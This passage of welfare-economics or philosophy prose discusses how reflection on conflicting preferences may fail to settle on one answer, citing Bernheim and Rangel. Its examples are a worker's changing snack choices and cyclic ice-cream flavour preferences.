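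Reflection may not lead to a single answer either. If we ask the worker after lunch which of her snack choices should count, she may say the apple, but in the late afternoon she may say the Mars bar. We could ask her which of these two answers should count, but that answer may also depend on when we ask. Bernheim and Rangel raise this objection to settling conflicts by choices between choices. There is no natural level at which to stop, and the choices at a higher level may also form cycles.

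The order of the questions may also matter. Someone whose preferences cycle among vanilla, chocolate and mint could end up favouring any of the three, depending on which preference she reverses. If she has no strong view about which to reverse, she may change whichever one she considers last. She is free to adopt the result, but another order might have led her to a different flavour. Someone buying her an ice cream could not work out in advance which flavour she would settle on, and would do better to ask her.
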